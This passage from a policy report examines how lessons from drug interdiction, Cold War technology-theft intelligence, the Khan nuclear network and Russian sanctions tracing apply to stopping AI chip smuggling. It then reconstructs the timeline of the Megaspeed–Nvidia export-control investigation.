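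The shortage has persisted. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2026) found that the service missed its main drug interdiction target in every fiscal year from 2015 to 2024, partly because it was short of vessels, aircraft and staff. Even so, counterdrug work is much better funded than chip enforcement. According to GAO, the Defense Department had about $580 million for fighting drug trafficking and organised crime in fiscal 2022, nearly five times the 2026 budget of BIS's enforcement unit.

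### How officials estimate the flow of cocaine

To know what share of cocaine they stop, officials need an estimate of the total. The older method starts with surveys of coca fields, usually from satellite images:

**Potential cocaine = area of coca × leaf per hectare × cocaine per tonne of leaf**

Suppose surveyors find 100,000 hectares of coca, each hectare yields 5 tonnes of leaf, and each tonne of leaf makes 1.5 kilograms of cocaine. Their estimate would be 750 tonnes of cocaine. If all three inputs were 10 percent too low, the true figure would be about 1,029 tonnes, and if all were 10 percent too high, it would be about 563. Analysts then had to allow for seizures, which agencies sometimes counted twice, and compare the result with uncertain estimates of how much Americans consumed.

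In the 1990s the government instead began adding up individual shipments in the Consolidated Counterdrug Database. *Reliable drug war data* (McSweeney, 2020) describes how officials from many agencies meet every quarter to examine evidence from informants, wiretaps, radar and foreign police. They remove duplicates and reject almost half of the possible shipments for lack of proof that cocaine was on board. If nobody seized the drugs, analysts estimate the load from the capacity of the boat or aircraft.

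McSweeney considers the database reliable and conservative, because it leaves out shipments that no agency noticed. It has two large gaps. It does not routinely capture cocaine hidden in container ships, and it records the most shipments where agencies already have ships and informants, a pattern its staff call the "spotlight effect".

Estimating loads from boats' capacity could make the total too high. Munsing and Lamb report that traffickers split shipments into smaller loads and send out empty boats as decoys. The quarterly review probably excludes most decoys, but a half-empty boat that escaped could still count as a full one.

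According to estimates that McSweeney compiled, about 1,250 tonnes of cocaine entered the routes between South America and the United States in 2015. Authorities removed 335 tonnes on the way and Americans consumed about 108, which leaves roughly 800 tonnes unaccounted for. Some went to Europe and other markets, and traffickers may have stored some. Other analysts attribute the gap to flaws in the database. Estimates of smuggled chips can't be cross-checked in this way, because nobody has an independent count of how many chips Chinese buyers are using.

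### Why drug figures have a bad reputation

The economist Peter Reuter criticised official drug statistics in a 1984 article, *The (Continued) Vitality of Mythical Numbers*. He borrowed the phrase "mythical numbers" from Max Singer, who had shown in 1971 that popular estimates of theft by New York's heroin addicts exceeded any plausible total for theft in the city. Reuter argued that such numbers persist because agencies benefit when a problem looks large and hardly anyone gains from correcting the figures.

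In 2001 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded more broadly in *Informing America's Policy on Illegal Drugs* that the government lacked the data to tell whether its spending on drug enforcement worked. Seizure counts could not show this because they also rise when smugglers send more, as is true of chips.

McSweeney thinks researchers have taken this scepticism too far, and points out that the shipment database is unclassified but little used. Yet McSweeney's account of how agencies adopted the database supports Reuter's point about incentives. The database's estimates of cocaine flow were more than 60 percent higher than the older ones the Coast Guard used, which made the same seizures look less successful. Several agencies kept using the older figures for years.

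Misleading figures still spread easily. A widely quoted claim that a US-led operation cut the flow of drugs by 62 percent was a misreading, according to InSight Crime's *The Contradiction Behind SouthCom's Drug Flow Reduction Claim*. The flow had supposedly fallen *to* 62 percent of its earlier level, a cut of 38 percent. McSweeney also criticises a United Nations report whose data suggest that police seize 64.5 percent of the world's cocaine. The calculation divides seizures of any purity by production of pure cocaine, so cutting agents inflate the result.

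If interdiction makes cocaine scarce, prices should rise. A 2001 government study found that military operations had, at best, brief and local effects on US wholesale prices, which fell from about $46 a gram in 1991 to under $30 in 2000.

### What happens when traffickers move

Traffickers respond to pressure by changing routes. The eastern Pacific's share of drugs smuggled into the United States rose from 30 percent in the late 1990s to 60 percent by 2003, when the task force had little authority there. Flights that once left from Colombia had moved almost entirely to Venezuela by 2009.

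*Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues, 2019) uses a computer simulation of Central America to study this process. Local traffickers in the model buy cocaine and pass it north. Two larger organisations choose which places to use, and a single enforcement agency chooses which routes to patrol each month. If a shipment crosses a patrolled route, the agency seizes all of it.

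Both sides learn from the result. The agency returns to routes where it made large seizures. Traffickers judge the risk of a route from experience, which in the model's standard setting works out as:

**Perceived risk = (months with a seizure + 2) ÷ (months observed + 2.5)**

After ten months without a seizure, a trafficker estimates the risk of seizure at 16 percent. Three seizures in those ten months would raise that estimate to 40 percent. An organisation opens new locations when its losses exceed what it will tolerate, and concentrates on fewer, more profitable ones when losses are low.

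The simulation reproduced the historical spread of trafficking southward from Guatemala and Honduras, and in many places it roughly matched the timing and size of cocaine flows in the government's database. A version without the large organisations did much worse, which suggests that traffickers coordinate across countries. When Magliocca and colleagues let the agency patrol more routes than in the standard setting, it seized more cocaine by weight, but the total value of its seizures did not rise significantly and the number of active trafficking locations did not fall.

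Magliocca and colleagues' results support the claim that pressure moves the trade around, but not their broader conclusion that interdiction is the reason trafficking is as widespread as it is. They took the total amount of cocaine in their model from the database, so they could not test whether interdiction discourages traffickers from shipping as much. The spotlight effect is also a problem, because some apparent movement in the data may reflect where agencies were looking.

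Even the narrower claim matters for chips. Suppose tighter checks cut diversion through Malaysia from 100 servers a month to 40, while diversion through Vietnam rises from 10 to 50. An official who looked only at Malaysia would report a fall of 60, but the total would have fallen by only 20. Intelligence agencies could study likely replacement routes before a crackdown begins, so that they have a baseline and some sources there. BIS's November 2026 licence requirement covers five countries at once, which makes the easiest alternative routes harder to use. It does not cover Vietnam or India, through which C4ADS has already traced restricted chips.

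Moving operations may be harder for chip smugglers than for cocaine traffickers, because a smuggler who uses a real data centre as cover cannot relocate it quickly. But a smuggler who uses a shell company can register another within days, so displacement is likely to be fastest for small orders through resellers.

### When allies limit what they share

Interdiction abroad depends on other governments, which can stop cooperating. In one joint operation, a US ship took over the pursuit of a drug boat and refused to let Guatemalan forces join the boarding. The ship seized 2.4 tonnes of cocaine, but Guatemala pulled out of joint counterdrug operations.

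A more serious dispute followed in September 2025, when the US military began destroying suspected drug boats instead of stopping and searching them. In November, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected boats because it believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. Secretary of State Marco Rubio disputed the report. Whether Britain has since resumed sharing is unconfirmed. Colombia's president also ordered a halt to intelligence sharing, though his government soon softened the order.

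Chip enforcement does not involve lethal force, so allies would have less reason to fear complicity. But the dispute shows that a government may care as much about how Washington uses the information it shares as about their common goal. Malaysia might help stop a shipment but object if the same information led to sanctions on a Malaysian bank. Agreeing on permitted uses in advance would make a sudden break in cooperation less likely.

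### What carries over to chips

The task force's main advantage at sea is that officers who find cocaine need no further proof that the cargo is illegal. A crate of Nvidia servers in Kuala Lumpur may be legal, so officers have to establish who ordered it and where it is going. Chips also travel in ordinary commercial freight, and the task force has the least visibility into cocaine shipped that way.

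Its sister organisation, JIATF-West, is a closer comparison. It targets the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Companies in Asia can lawfully make and sell these chemicals, and typically ship them in commercial containers. JIATF-West officials told GAO that diversion is difficult to detect. The task force gathers intelligence and works with foreign police, including by training them to trace money. It has no ships or aircraft, and says that having them would not change its approach. GAO found in 2019 that the task force had no consistent measure of its overall effectiveness, so its record does not show how well this approach works.

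In other respects, chips are easier to trace than cocaine. Only a few companies make the leading chips, and each has a serial number that can link it to its first buyer. Chips are also not consumed when used, and may run for years in a data centre that needs power and cooling. If the data centre is in China, though, American investigators probably cannot inspect it.

Seizures should also hurt chip smugglers more, because they pay a much larger part of the final price at the start. Ignoring transport, bribes and other costs, the share of goods that a smuggler can lose before failing to recover the purchase price is:

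**Maximum loss = 1 − purchase price ÷ resale price**

Magliocca and colleagues used a price of $4,500 per kilogram for cocaine in Panama. At a US wholesale price of about $30,000, a trafficker could lose 85 percent of the cocaine and still cover the cost of buying it. A smuggler who resells H200 servers for 50 percent more than they cost could lose only a third of them, or half if they sold for twice their cost. The comparison is rough because the cocaine prices come from different years, but the difference is large.

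Smugglers could raise their prices to cover the losses, as sellers of B300 servers may have done after the Super Micro charges. Chinese buyers might pay the higher prices, particularly if the state supported them. Even so, stopping a fifth or a quarter of shipments could make chips noticeably more expensive in China, whereas similar interception rates have had little effect on the price of cocaine.

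## What intelligence against nuclear and technology smuggling achieved

Past efforts against weapons technology smuggling are a closer guide to AI chips than efforts against cocaine smuggling, because the same computer, machine tool or microchip can be used for civilian manufacturing or for missiles. In the early 1980s, a source inside the KGB exposed how Moscow obtained Western technology. Two decades later, spies penetrated a network that sold nuclear equipment. Since 2022, investigators have used mostly open records to trace Western components found in Russian weapons.

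### The Farewell documents

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated from 1949 to 1994. The KGB, the Soviet security service, ran a unit called Directorate T to obtain technology that Soviet industry could not buy or make. Its officers abroad, known as Line X, joined trade delegations and worked through dummy companies.

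In *Duping the Soviets*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Gus Weiss recalls that US intelligence agencies paid little attention to Soviet technology theft in the early 1970s. Nobody had asked them to collect intelligence on it, and they had few sources, if any. When Weiss and other officials asked for help, the agencies replied that they had no evidence of a Soviet plan. Their reply proved little, because they were not looking for evidence. Agencies could miss chip smuggling for the same reason if it ranks low among their priorities.

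The evidence came from Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated what Directorate T collected. He had volunteered to spy for French intelligence, which code-named him "Farewell". He photographed 4,000 KGB documents, and President Mitterrand offered the material to President Reagan in July 1981. It named more than 200 Line X officers and gave over 100 leads to people they had recruited. It also described what Moscow had obtained and what it still wanted.

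Soviet requests for Western technology could be very specific. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) gives several examples. One request, for technical documents on particular models of the IBM 370 computer, listed IBM as the source and the KGB as the collector. Another was for an American memory-chip tester, which the Soviets obtained and copied. With a list of such requests, officials would know which company to warn and which export licence applications to examine closely.

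The Defense Department's paper says the collectors met about a third of the requests each year, while Weiss says they had met between two-thirds and three-quarters. Both figures could be right if unmet requests stayed on the list. If collectors met a third of the outstanding requests each year, they would have met about 70 percent of the original requests after three years.

### What Farewell changed

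According to Weiss, technology transfer became a top intelligence priority "overnight". The CIA set up a centre to study it, and the Pentagon created groups to assess the damage and tighten controls. But Farewell may not have been the only cause. In the CIA's *Summary Report on Technology Transfer to Communist Countries* (1981), Director William Casey announced the new centre in response to questions senators had raised earlier that year.

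Casey admitted that the agencies had played only a "marginal role" in regulating technology transfer. He also reported that the intelligence staffs at Commerce and the Treasury were receiving more useful intelligence because they had defined their needs more precisely, with help from the NSA and the CIA. BIS could do the same for chips by telling the agencies which brokers, products and routes it most needs to know about.

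Farewell's clearest result was the damage to Line X. The CIA's deputy director briefed allied governments in Europe, which led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. Weiss says Line X's European operations collapsed, though some Soviet military intelligence officers escaped exposure.

In 1985, the Office of the Secretary of Defense still described two active Soviet collection programmes. One sought individual designs and samples, mainly through spies, and the other bought manufacturing equipment in bulk, partly through private middlemen. Soviet buyers had acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics since the early 1970s. Expelling spies would have done less to stop the middlemen, who are the closer parallel to today's chip brokers.

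Weiss also proposed supplying Line X with products that would look genuine but later fail. He writes that altered computer chips reached Soviet military equipment and that flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline. Because the idea was his, his claim that the programme had "great success" needs independent support. A column in the Taipei Times (2004) attributed a huge explosion in Siberia to CIA computer sabotage, but Weiss mentions no explosion and the story remains disputed.

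Weiss thought the deception would work even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then distrust everything they had stolen. The same tactic would be riskier with AI chips. If a Chinese buyer found a sabotaged Nvidia chip, lawful customers around the world might distrust theirs too.

It is much harder to tell how far Farewell held back the Soviet military. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, cites a Pentagon calculation, based on the Farewell documents, that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years by the mid-1980s. Yet Weiss cites a Soviet science adviser who later put the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years. The estimates may cover different products and dates, but they are too far apart to show what better enforcement achieved.

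CoCom also missed some serious violations. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets advanced milling equipment, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Technicians were still fine-tuning the software at Soviet sites in 1984, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. American analysts discovered the new propellers only in 1987. One undetected violation can also encourage others. Toshiba had at first refused to sell, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar machines.

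*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy was bad at absorbing the technology it obtained, and that controls will achieve less against China, whose companies are much better at this. The argument applies more strongly to chipmaking equipment, which a country can study and copy, than to finished AI chips, since a buyer can use a smuggled H100 without knowing how to make one. Each chip that officials stop therefore denies the buyer some computing power, at least until the buyer replaces it.

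### How agencies penetrated the Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist, built a network to buy parts for his country's centrifuges, the spinning machines that can enrich uranium for a bomb. He then used it to sell the technology to other countries. Iran and North Korea were customers before Libya, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?*.

Britain's Iraq Inquiry reported that by early 2000, intelligence had shown that Khan was discussing nuclear sales and was at the centre of an international network. The fullest official American account is the 2005 report of the Silberman–Robb commission, which reviewed US intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. Its chapter on Libya, *Case Study*, says that by 2000 the agencies also knew the network was shipping centrifuge technology there. Another chapter, *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response*, credits spies working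 for the CIA alongside British counterparts. The operational details remain classified.

According to a press report summarised in OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, the CIA had penetrated a Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts. In August 2003, five containers left Malaysia for Dubai, where someone relabelled the cargo "used machinery" and moved it to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. Italian authorities seized the parts that October, before they could reach Libya. A source at the factory could explain what was really in the containers, whereas a customs officer would have learned very little from the label, as with "adapters" in the southern Texas chip case.

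On 19 December 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Negotiations had begun before the seizure. CIA and British officials had been meeting Libyan representatives for months, and a joint team had visited Libya that autumn, according to The Washington Times (2004). But the cargo gave American and British officials proof of a secret enrichment programme, and the commission judged this a critical factor in Libya's decision. It also thought slow technical progress might have made Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, more willing to give the programme up.

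Inspectors then removed centrifuges, uranium gas and nuclear weapon designs from Libya. The disclosures also exposed Khan so publicly that Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, had to stop him, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006). The intelligence was most useful here for putting pressure on governments. Similar evidence about chips might persuade Malaysia to close a front company even if prosecutors could never use it in court.

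The agencies were better at tracking Libya's purchases than at judging what it could do with them. In 1999 they estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon by 2015. Two years later they moved the date to 2007, which inspections showed was unrealistic. The commission found that analysts had often treated buying equipment as proof of being able to use it, partly because so much of their intelligence was about purchases. An analyst who sees 10,000 GPUs arrive in China could make a similar mistake by assuming they form one working cluster. A cluster also needs networking equipment, electricity and skilled engineers, and the buyer might instead resell the chips in small lots.

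### Whether to watch or act

More than three years passed between the early intelligence on Khan's sales and the seizure of the *BBC China*. Watching a network can reveal its other suppliers and customers, while an early arrest may warn them and expose the source. In Khan's case, waiting also produced evidence that Libya and Pakistan could not easily dismiss. But the network kept supplying Libya in the meantime, and agencies could not undo all of the damage, because even after seizing centrifuges they could not be sure of finding every copy of a weapon design.

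Some critics think the United States waited far longer. In *Fallout*, Collins and Frantz accuse the CIA of turning "a dismissive eye" to the network for more than a quarter of a century. Iran told inspectors that it held 13 official meetings with the suppliers between 1994 and 1999, before the agencies gained detailed access around 2000. Those meetings are better evidence of earlier failures than of the harm done by watching the network from 2000 to 2003. It is unclear whether meetings with Iran continued after 1999.

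Acting early can also do hidden harm. The Carnegie Endowment argues that severe US sanctions on Pakistan in 1990 pushed Khan's network "into overdrive". The sanctions also left Washington with less influence over the Pakistani government and without contacts who might have helped uncover the network. Penalties on a country through which chips pass could likewise end the cooperation that investigators need.

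With chips, officials can estimate the cost of waiting. Suppose they are watching a network that moves 500 chips a month and could shut it down today. If they wait six months, another 3,000 chips get through. In return, they might identify a second network of the same size, which would otherwise run for two more years and move 12,000 chips. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of finding that network is above 25 percent:

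**Minimum chance of finding the second network = chips lost by waiting ÷ chips the second network would move**

If there is a 20 percent chance that the first network notices the surveillance, escapes and runs for two more years, the expected loss rises by 2,400 chips, and officials would need a 45 percent chance of finding the second network to justify waiting. If they waited a year without that risk, they would need a 50 percent chance. Officials could set a review date at the start so that an investigation does not continue simply because it is still producing interesting reports.

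Agencies can sometimes stop restricted goods and still follow the shipment. Weiss describes how the Commerce Department discovered a dummy company trying to obtain a restricted computer for Line X. Officials intercepted the container and replaced the computer with sandbags for the buyer to find. A similar substitution could keep chips out of China while investigators followed the container, though the smugglers would learn of the operation when they opened it.

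Acting in time also requires quick decisions. In 2005, the Silberman–Robb commission found that the intelligence agencies were "ill-equipped" to support interdiction. Analysts could take weeks to write finished reports, and the White House group that chose which shipments to target met once a week. The commission recommended closer work with BIS and a joint task force supported by a rapid decision process like the one for drug cases. These proposals resemble Chung's plan for chips, so the need for faster links between intelligence and export enforcement has been apparent for at least two decades.

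### Western components in Russian weapons

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and other partners restricted exports of components that Russian arms makers needed. Ukrainian forces have since recovered many of these components from missiles, drones and vehicles. By early 2024, Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had found almost 2,800 foreign parts and attributed 72 percent of them to the United States and only 4 percent to China, according to Re: Russia (2024).

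Those shares show only where the parts originated. A part number can identify the manufacturer, but investigators need sales or customs records to find the middlemen who sold the parts to Russia. In *Russian Company Elmak Procures High Priority Items for Russia's War Efforts*, Albright and Faragasso used trade data to show that one Russian trading company had imported more than $5 million worth of Western electronics, almost all through China. According to Militarnyi's *Researchers Identify 160 Companies Supplying Western Components to Russian Defense Industry*, the news site The Insider identified 160 intermediaries by comparing Russian procurement data with customs records.

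The allies also agreed on which goods mattered most. Their Common High Priority List covers 50 types of product in six tiers. The top tier consists of integrated circuits that Russia needs for precision weapons and cannot make itself. Lower tiers include bearings, optical parts and computer-controlled machine tools. Banks and exporters can concentrate their checks on these goods, as FinCEN's alerts asked banks to do. The list has improved company checks and government oversight of parts that few people had considered sensitive, according to IISS's *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025). But Russian buyers have turned to markets outside the allied countries.

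*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a study for the Kyiv School of Economics, found that the value of Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half for an extended period, even though its war industry needed more of them. China's share of these imports rose from 25–30 percent before the war to about 75–85 percent. The study relies on data from Russia's trading partners because Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022. It therefore misses shipments that are absent from those countries' records or falsely described in them.

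China's share grew for two reasons. For machine tools, the only tier in which Russia's imports increased, Russia replaced Western products with Chinese ones. For processors, Hong Kong took over much of the trade that had come directly from coalition countries. Risinger and Hilgenstock think many of these chips may still be Western products shipped by a new route. Chinese AI companies can likewise buy Chinese chips from Huawei or obtain Nvidia chips through other countries.

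Studies agree that Russia has paid more for many restricted goods, but they measure the increase differently:

| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Finland institute | Prices of controlled Chinese goods in 2021 and 2024 | Up 87% for Russia, 9% for other buyers |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia and China's other customers paid China in 2025 | Russia paid about 300% more |
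| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia paid all suppliers, against world prices | Less than 50% more for most of the war |

The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026) reported the Bank of Finland results. According to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, which covers the same research, Russian spending on Chinese ball bearings rose by 76 percent between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell by 13 percent, so the average price roughly doubled. Anyone who looked only at the value of the trade would have concluded that Russia was getting more bearings.

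Prices did not always rise after new enforcement. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise after December 2023, when the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that served Russia's arms industry. They do not claim that the controls caused the price changes, and they do not measure how long Russian factories waited for parts.

Russia's missile production rose even though imports fell, from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 by the end of 2023, according to Re: Russia. Production might have grown faster without the controls, but nobody can observe that directly. Most published tracing relies on recovered hardware and trade records, and what secret intelligence has added is not public.

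### How far the comparison with chips holds

Some writers on AI policy think controls on nuclear technology are a good model for chip controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares chips to enriched uranium, because access to chips strongly affects what an AI developer can do, and argues that similar export controls could keep chips from dangerous groups. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that large-scale chip smuggling has continued despite tight controls and a supply chain dominated by a few companies.

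The nuclear model fits chip smuggling poorly partly because chips are smuggled in much larger numbers, so agencies need to disrupt the trade repeatedly. One well-chosen seizure, of five containers on the *BBC China*, proved that Libya had a secret enrichment programme and helped to end its nuclear programme. The 72 servers that Malaysian customs officers stopped at Kuala Lumpur's airport would hold 576 chips if each had eight, or about 0.4 percent of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024.

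| | Khan network | Russian arms procurement | AI chip smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Centrifuge parts and weapon designs | Electronics, bearings and machine tools | A few models of advanced processor |
| Scale | Five containers in the decisive seizure | Billions of dollars a year | Probably tens or hundreds of thousands of chips a year |
| International support for controls | Wide | A large coalition, without China | Narrower, and uncertain in transit countries |
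| Physical evidence | Equipment that Libya handed over | Parts from recovered weapons | Occasional seizures and inspections |

International support may matter even more. Khan's centrifuge parts came from Malaysia, which is now a common route for chips, but its government has more reason to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons than to protect an American lead in AI. Even close US allies have more trade to lose than they did under CoCom. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

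The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, offers little help. Its 42 members, which include Russia but not China, each decide what to export, and the arrangement names no target country. The United States therefore has to negotiate chip controls with one government at a time, and Chinese companies have used the delays to stockpile restricted technology.

Vetrov's lists of Soviet technology requests were valuable because the requests were secret. Chinese demand for Nvidia chips is obvious, and some universities name the models they want in public tenders. A source inside a Chinese buyer would also be more useful today for revealing which brokers the buyer trusts, how it pays them and which routes they plan to use next.

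The Russian price data suggest that smugglers could withstand heavy losses. If Chinese buyers became as dependent on smugglers as Russia is on Chinese suppliers, and paid a 300 percent mark-up, a smuggler could lose three-quarters of the chips and still break even. At the 50 percent mark-up on H200 servers, a smuggler could lose only a third. Chinese AI companies would probably turn to Huawei or rent chips abroad before paying 300 percent more, but agencies should not assume that a moderate rise in seizures would end the trade.

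## The Megaspeed case: what agencies suspected and when the government acted

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in 2024 but did not put it on the Entity List until November 2026. Megaspeed has acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). Better intelligence might have led the government to act earlier, or officials might already have known enough and chosen to wait.

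Outsiders can examine the timing of the Megaspeed case because a scandal led the parties to publish dates they would normally keep secret. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 11 November 2026, partly over a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former chief executive of Megaspeed. The board reinstated him eleven days later, according to Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026). Lawmakers treat the relationship as a security matter because some US officials suspect she had links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed describes its business as "legitimate and lawful", according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nobody has proved in court that Megaspeed diverted chips.

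### The timeline

The main US dates come from a joint statement that the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department released in mid-November. Singapore's account comes from the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, supplied other details under oath. Accounts of meetings inside the US government come from press reports that mostly cite unnamed officials.

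| Date | What happened | Who had reason for suspicion | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opened an investigation | Commerce | BIS, by writing to sellers or proposing a listing |
| Late 2024 | US authorities sought records about Megaspeed, according to Teter | Commerce, probably Nvidia | BIS or Nvidia |
| February 2025 | Singapore opened a separate inquiry | Commerce, Singapore | Singapore's police, under local law |
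| May 2025 | BIS asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records | Commerce, Singapore, Nvidia | Nvidia, by refusing orders |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, though Teter says October | The same three | BIS, by stopping other sellers |
| 24 June 2025 | BIS inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang; Singapore's police took her passport | Both governments, Nvidia | Both governments |
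| After the inspection | The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation | Prosecutors as well | Prosecutors; BIS could still seek a listing |
| Autumn 2025 | White House and intelligence officials reportedly began pressing Commerce | Several agencies | The committee that decides listings |
| February 2026 | Singapore returned the passport | Both governments | US prosecutors, with less access to her |
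| May 2026 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick received an intelligence memo | Commerce's leadership | Commerce and the committee |
| 5 November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Lutnick why Megaspeed was not listed | The cabinet | Commerce and the committee |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS filed the rule adding Megaspeed to the Entity List | The public | BIS, by refusing licences |
| 1–3 December 2026 | Congress questioned Huang twice and Teter once | The public | Congress |

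### What the two governments knew by mid-2025

Commerce says its investigation began with "proactive monitoring" for chip diversion. It has not said whether this monitoring relied on secret intelligence, export filings or commercial trade data. By the end of June 2025, BIS had asked for Nvidia's sales records, inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. Investigators could do all of this without secret intelligence, but they may still have lacked proof of where the servers went after they reached Malaysia.

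Singapore's police were investigating the same problem. They suspected that companies had made false declarations when buying servers, and wanted to know whether the servers had gone on from Malaysia to another country. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on the day of the BIS inspection. Two friendly governments therefore investigated the same company for more than four months while at least one of them did not know about the other's investigation.

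Singapore's investigators wanted information about Super Micro, the American supplier of the servers, but found the company uncooperative. They asked US officials for help on 7 July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September. Singapore says it has received little help. In February 2026 its police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly understating her role at Megaspeed, barred her from returning to Singapore and gave back her passport, and she left the same day.

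This is the best public evidence that poor information sharing hindered the case. However, the US government may have had a reason for its silence. In March 2026, weeks after she left, prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder, and they might have feared that helping Singapore would expose their own case. More American help would also have been of limited use, because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its police needed evidence of a false declaration in Singapore, and evidence that chips had reached China would have been only part of that.

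Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for eight months, probably the easiest time for American investigators to question her again. Whether they did is not public. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage, and its inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues.

### What Nvidia was told

According to Gioino, Nvidia says that it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily and that BIS never sent it an "is informed" letter about the company. Commerce could easily disprove this if it were false, so it is probably true. Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has asked Commerce for a list of every such letter since January 2025. The list may confirm Nvidia's account, but it would not cover a letter sent in 2024.

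Nvidia did receive less formal signals. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Teter told lawmakers US authorities had sought records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, months before the broader BIS request of May 2025. A request for records does not forbid a sale, but it gives the seller good reason to look harder at the customer. No public account mentions a "red flag" letter or a briefing on the intelligence. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has asked why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns.

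BIS could have stopped Nvidia's direct sales at any time after it became suspicious, since an "is informed" letter needs no vote by other agencies. Investigators might have held back to avoid alerting Megaspeed. That explanation is weaker after 24 June 2025, when they interviewed the company's chief executive in person.

The date of Nvidia's own block is in dispute. The joint statement and Nvidia's spokesperson give June 2025. Teter was "certain" that he ordered it in October, according to Sharpe Research, which read the transcript of his interview. He recalled ordering it because Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff open some crates during a site check in Malaysia. Both dates could be right if Nvidia paused some sales in June and made the block formal in October, but nobody has said so.

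The difference matters because Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia's announced cut-off. At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, that would be about 23,000 chips. If the block began in October, Nvidia might have supplied some of them over the summer. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter also indicated that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that build its chips into servers and sell them in Southeast Asia about the block. Megaspeed could then have kept buying from those manufacturers, whereas an Entity List entry would have applied to every seller.

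Accounts of what Jensen Huang knew also differ. Teter testified that he told Huang about the block "right away" and that Huang accepted it. Huang told senators he had learned the reason for it only that week, between his two appearances. Sharpe Research points out that Teter never explicitly says he gave Huang the reason, so the two accounts do not directly contradict each other. Teter also agreed that no single person at Nvidia was in charge of export compliance. A government warning might therefore have reached someone without the authority to stop a sale.

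Huang said in his prepared statement that Nvidia had complied with export controls and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any Nvidia chips to China. He later conceded that some Nvidia chips had reached China.

### Nvidia's call to Commerce and the move to Justice

In 2025, Jensen Huang and two senior Nvidia executives met Alice Huang and a lawyer for Megaspeed to discuss Singapore's investigation. Teter learned of the meeting by email and understood that his colleagues wanted him to find out what was happening. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he spoke to Megaspeed's lawyer and Alice Huang, then to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Kessler referred him to the bureau's enforcement officials, who told him that it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an ongoing investigation.

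The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Teter was in contact with the investigators in August 2025 and that their work then stopped (recounted in Stanciuc, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, 2026). Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book" (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026). In the joint statement, Commerce and Justice say that Justice took the lead after the June inspection, but they give no date for the change and do not mention Teter.

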